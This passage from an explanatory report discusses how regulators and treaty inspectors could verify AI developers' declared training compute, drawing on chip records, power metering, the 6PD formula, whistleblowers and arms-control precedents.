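| Speed in practice, FLOP per second | 4 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Chips needed for 90 days | 32,000 | 13,000 |
| Power | 42 MW | 26 MW |
| Time on a 946 MW site | 4.0 days | 2.4 days |
| Share of the site's yearly energy | 1.1% | 0.7% |

At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, every figure below the first row is ten times smaller. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect better hardware and algorithms. Raising it would make the runs it covers easier to detect but leave more models outside the rules.

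### Records held by others

Suppliers' records exposed Iraq's purchases of growth medium, and AI chips also come from few suppliers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and partly because several sites can train one model together. Records of chip sales could show that a company owns far more chips than it has declared. But this would be weaker evidence than Iraq's 17 t of growth medium, which its hospitals could not have used, because a company could easily have ordinary uses for 100,000 extra chips.

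A developer that rents its chips leaves invoices with a cloud company. Erben and colleagues think such companies could verify how much compute a customer used without seeing its trade secrets. An invoice alone sets only an upper limit, because it lists chip-hours but not how fast the chips ran. An invoice for 32,000 H100 chips over 90 days would list about 69 million chip-hours, which is enough for 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed, 10^26 at 40% of peak, or about 6 × 10^25 at 25%.

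Electricity suppliers can confirm a site's size. The Memphis utility announced in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW. An inspector would also need fuel records for the site's gas turbines, because their output does not pass through the utility's meters.

### Independent estimates and insiders

Training compute can also be estimated from the model itself. For some dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation, the Commission's guidelines give the approximation

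C ≈ 6 × P × D

The guidelines estimate training compute, in FLOP, as about six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. In their example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

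Erben and colleagues suggest that auditors compare this result with the figure calculated from chips and running time as a way to verify declarations. The two figures need not match exactly, because the formula leaves out work such as generating synthetic training data. They are also not fully independent if the developer supplies the inputs for both.

Outsiders rarely have either set of inputs for a closed model, one whose developer does not publish its parameters. Erben and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of specialised reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. Independent estimates for the closed models of 2026 are therefore few and rough, and a regulator could seldom use one to contradict a developer's declaration.

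There can be innocent reasons why a model performs much better than its declared compute would suggest. Training methods improve, so later models need less compute for the same ability. A small model can also learn from the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the guidelines do not require the developer to count the compute used to train the large model.

Employees may know how much compute a developer actually used. The AI Office has opened an anonymous reporting channel for people with a professional connection to a developer, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Anonymity may encourage reports from people who know that a figure is false but would not risk their careers to say so. *Verifying International Agreements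 on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs a large team to operate thousands of chips, though many of its members may never see the total that the company reports.

### No residue, and one set of chips for everything

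Inspectors could still date the plutonium dust in North Korea's glove boxes years later, and CFC-11 stays in the air for decades. A training run, by contrast, draws power and gives off heat only while it lasts. The finished model remains, but its developer controls access to it, and there is no established way to work out from the model alone how many operations produced it. Electricity bills also remain, but they cover everything the site did, not just the training run.

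Checks are therefore easiest during the run, so the date of the declaration matters. A very large site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in four days, well within the two weeks the AI Act allows for a notice. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run. An inspector would then know when to check the meters.

After a training run, the decisive evidence is in the developer's logs, which record which chips were used for which model and for how long. The Commission can demand documents but must then decide whether to believe them, whereas IAEA inspectors who doubted North Korea's operating records could take their own samples from the glove boxes.

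The same chips also do work that the rule does not count. An exhaust limit applies to everything that leaves the tailpipe, but a data centre may train a model, run failed experiments and answer customers' questions on the same day. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10 must count the computing used to generate all 100. It does not have to count evaluations, exploratory research, experiments whose results it discards, or the training of auxiliary models that help to train the main one.

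These exclusions are reasonable, but they make WorldCom's reclassification of expenses the closest precedent for a false compute report. Honest developers may also disagree about how to classify compute, for example over whether an experiment failed completely or supplied some data for the final model.

The remedy used on WorldCom's accounts also carries over in part. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a project and declares 9 × 10^24 as training compute. The chip-hours reflect the total however the developer labels the work. A regulator who asks for both figures learns that the developer has excluded 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by labelling it as something other than training, and can ask for the logs of the largest excluded items. The difference alone would not prove that the labels were wrong.

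### Proposals for verification

Baker and colleagues, mostly researchers at the RAND think tank, build on the IAEA's approach and separate checks on declared uses of compute from the search for undeclared ones. For declared uses, a verifier must establish that the developer produced the model as claimed and that the model has the required properties. For undeclared ones, the verifier must account for the chips in known data centres and establish that there are no hidden data centres. A weakness in any one of these checks weakens the whole system.

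They describe six kinds of evidence, each of which could cover all these tasks. One comes from security features built into the chips, which could record what the chips did. Two come from devices added to the data centre, one to intercept the data that chips exchange and the other to measure physical quantities such as power. The other three come from people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. Satellite pictures are a less robust supplement.

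The proposal with power meters is most like the electricity balance above. A secure computer would repeat parts of the declared work to check the results, and the meters would show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. For this to work, researchers still have to predict how efficiently a given task should run and how much power it should draw. The accuracy of those predictions determines whether the error in the balance is 5% or smaller.

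The working paper by Baker and colleagues had not been formally peer reviewed. They say the measures that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical measures until research advances substantially. They consider projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so they do not claim to detect smaller ones.

Scher and Thiergart divide the problem in a similar way. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Each site would then keep a register of what its chips did. The verifier would check enough entries to show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

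This standard is demanding for the 946 MW site. Its 730,000 chips provide about 6.4 billion chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 69 million, so inspectors would have to verify nearly 99% of the site's chip-hours to rule one out. Scher and Thiergart call their own method of rerunning declared work "a tall order", because it would need a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets. Most of their other methods also need years of research. They are more hopeful about physical access, which they think can often replace technology that does not yet exist.

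Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could avoid part of the accounting by limiting the data connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, which requires little outside traffic, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. An inspector would then check the cables rather than the developer's description of the work. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. It suits a site that has agreed to do no large-scale training, but not a developer that trains models every week.

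### Inspectors for an AI treaty

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for lessons in a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an international organisation 47% of the time, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often.

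They conclude from this that an AI treaty among many countries would need its own organisation to continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger an inspection, because governments are reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful ally. This would address a real weakness, since the IAEA had never used its right to special inspections before the Gulf War. But the percentages show which arrangements negotiators chose, not which ones caught cheating, and they did the analysis at a two-day research event.

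Andersson Sundén and colleagues also say where the comparison with weapons fails. AI chips have both civilian and military uses, so finding them proves little. Inspectors at the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so a treaty organisation would struggle to keep good staff. AI changes within 6 to 24 months, and the inspection rules would have to change with it.

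Under the INF Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. Similar checks may not work for AI, because a trained model is a file that can be sent out over a cable.

### The sceptical case

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better technology alone will solve the problem. He considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a set size. To check compliance, each side would need data on the other's chips and their use. Over time, the same data could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its equipment is and how fast the country could mobilise its computing power. Better analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also lets them extract more secrets from the data. Governments may respond by sharing less,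 which increases doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

In his view, how much doubt a government will accept is a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a measurement. They could not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

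The objection about secrets is weaker against a law such as the AI Act, because the Commission must keep the data confidential and developers that want to sell in Europe cannot simply walk away from the talks. Even so, Pfizer's anger over the Russian visits shows that companies may resist inspections that threaten their trade secrets. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) reviewed five security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and expect that how much openness states accept will depend on how serious they think the risks are. If they are right, Daley's cycle could weaken after a serious accident, though inspectors would need to have working methods by then.

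Daley also questions whether compute is the right quantity to regulate. He considers it a sensible choice for now, because a large training run needs visible industrial resources. But some models improve by using more compute on each answer after training, which a training threshold does not cover. Erben and colleagues agree that the link between training compute and ability has weakened, and recommend using the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

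Daley's last objection is that inspectors may discover an undeclared run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, too late to prevent it. The tuna commission could still cut Japan's quota after years of hidden catches, and Volkswagen could recall its cars, but recalling a model works only while the developer controls every copy. Daley therefore wants monitoring during the run and a procedure for quickly challenging suspicious activity.
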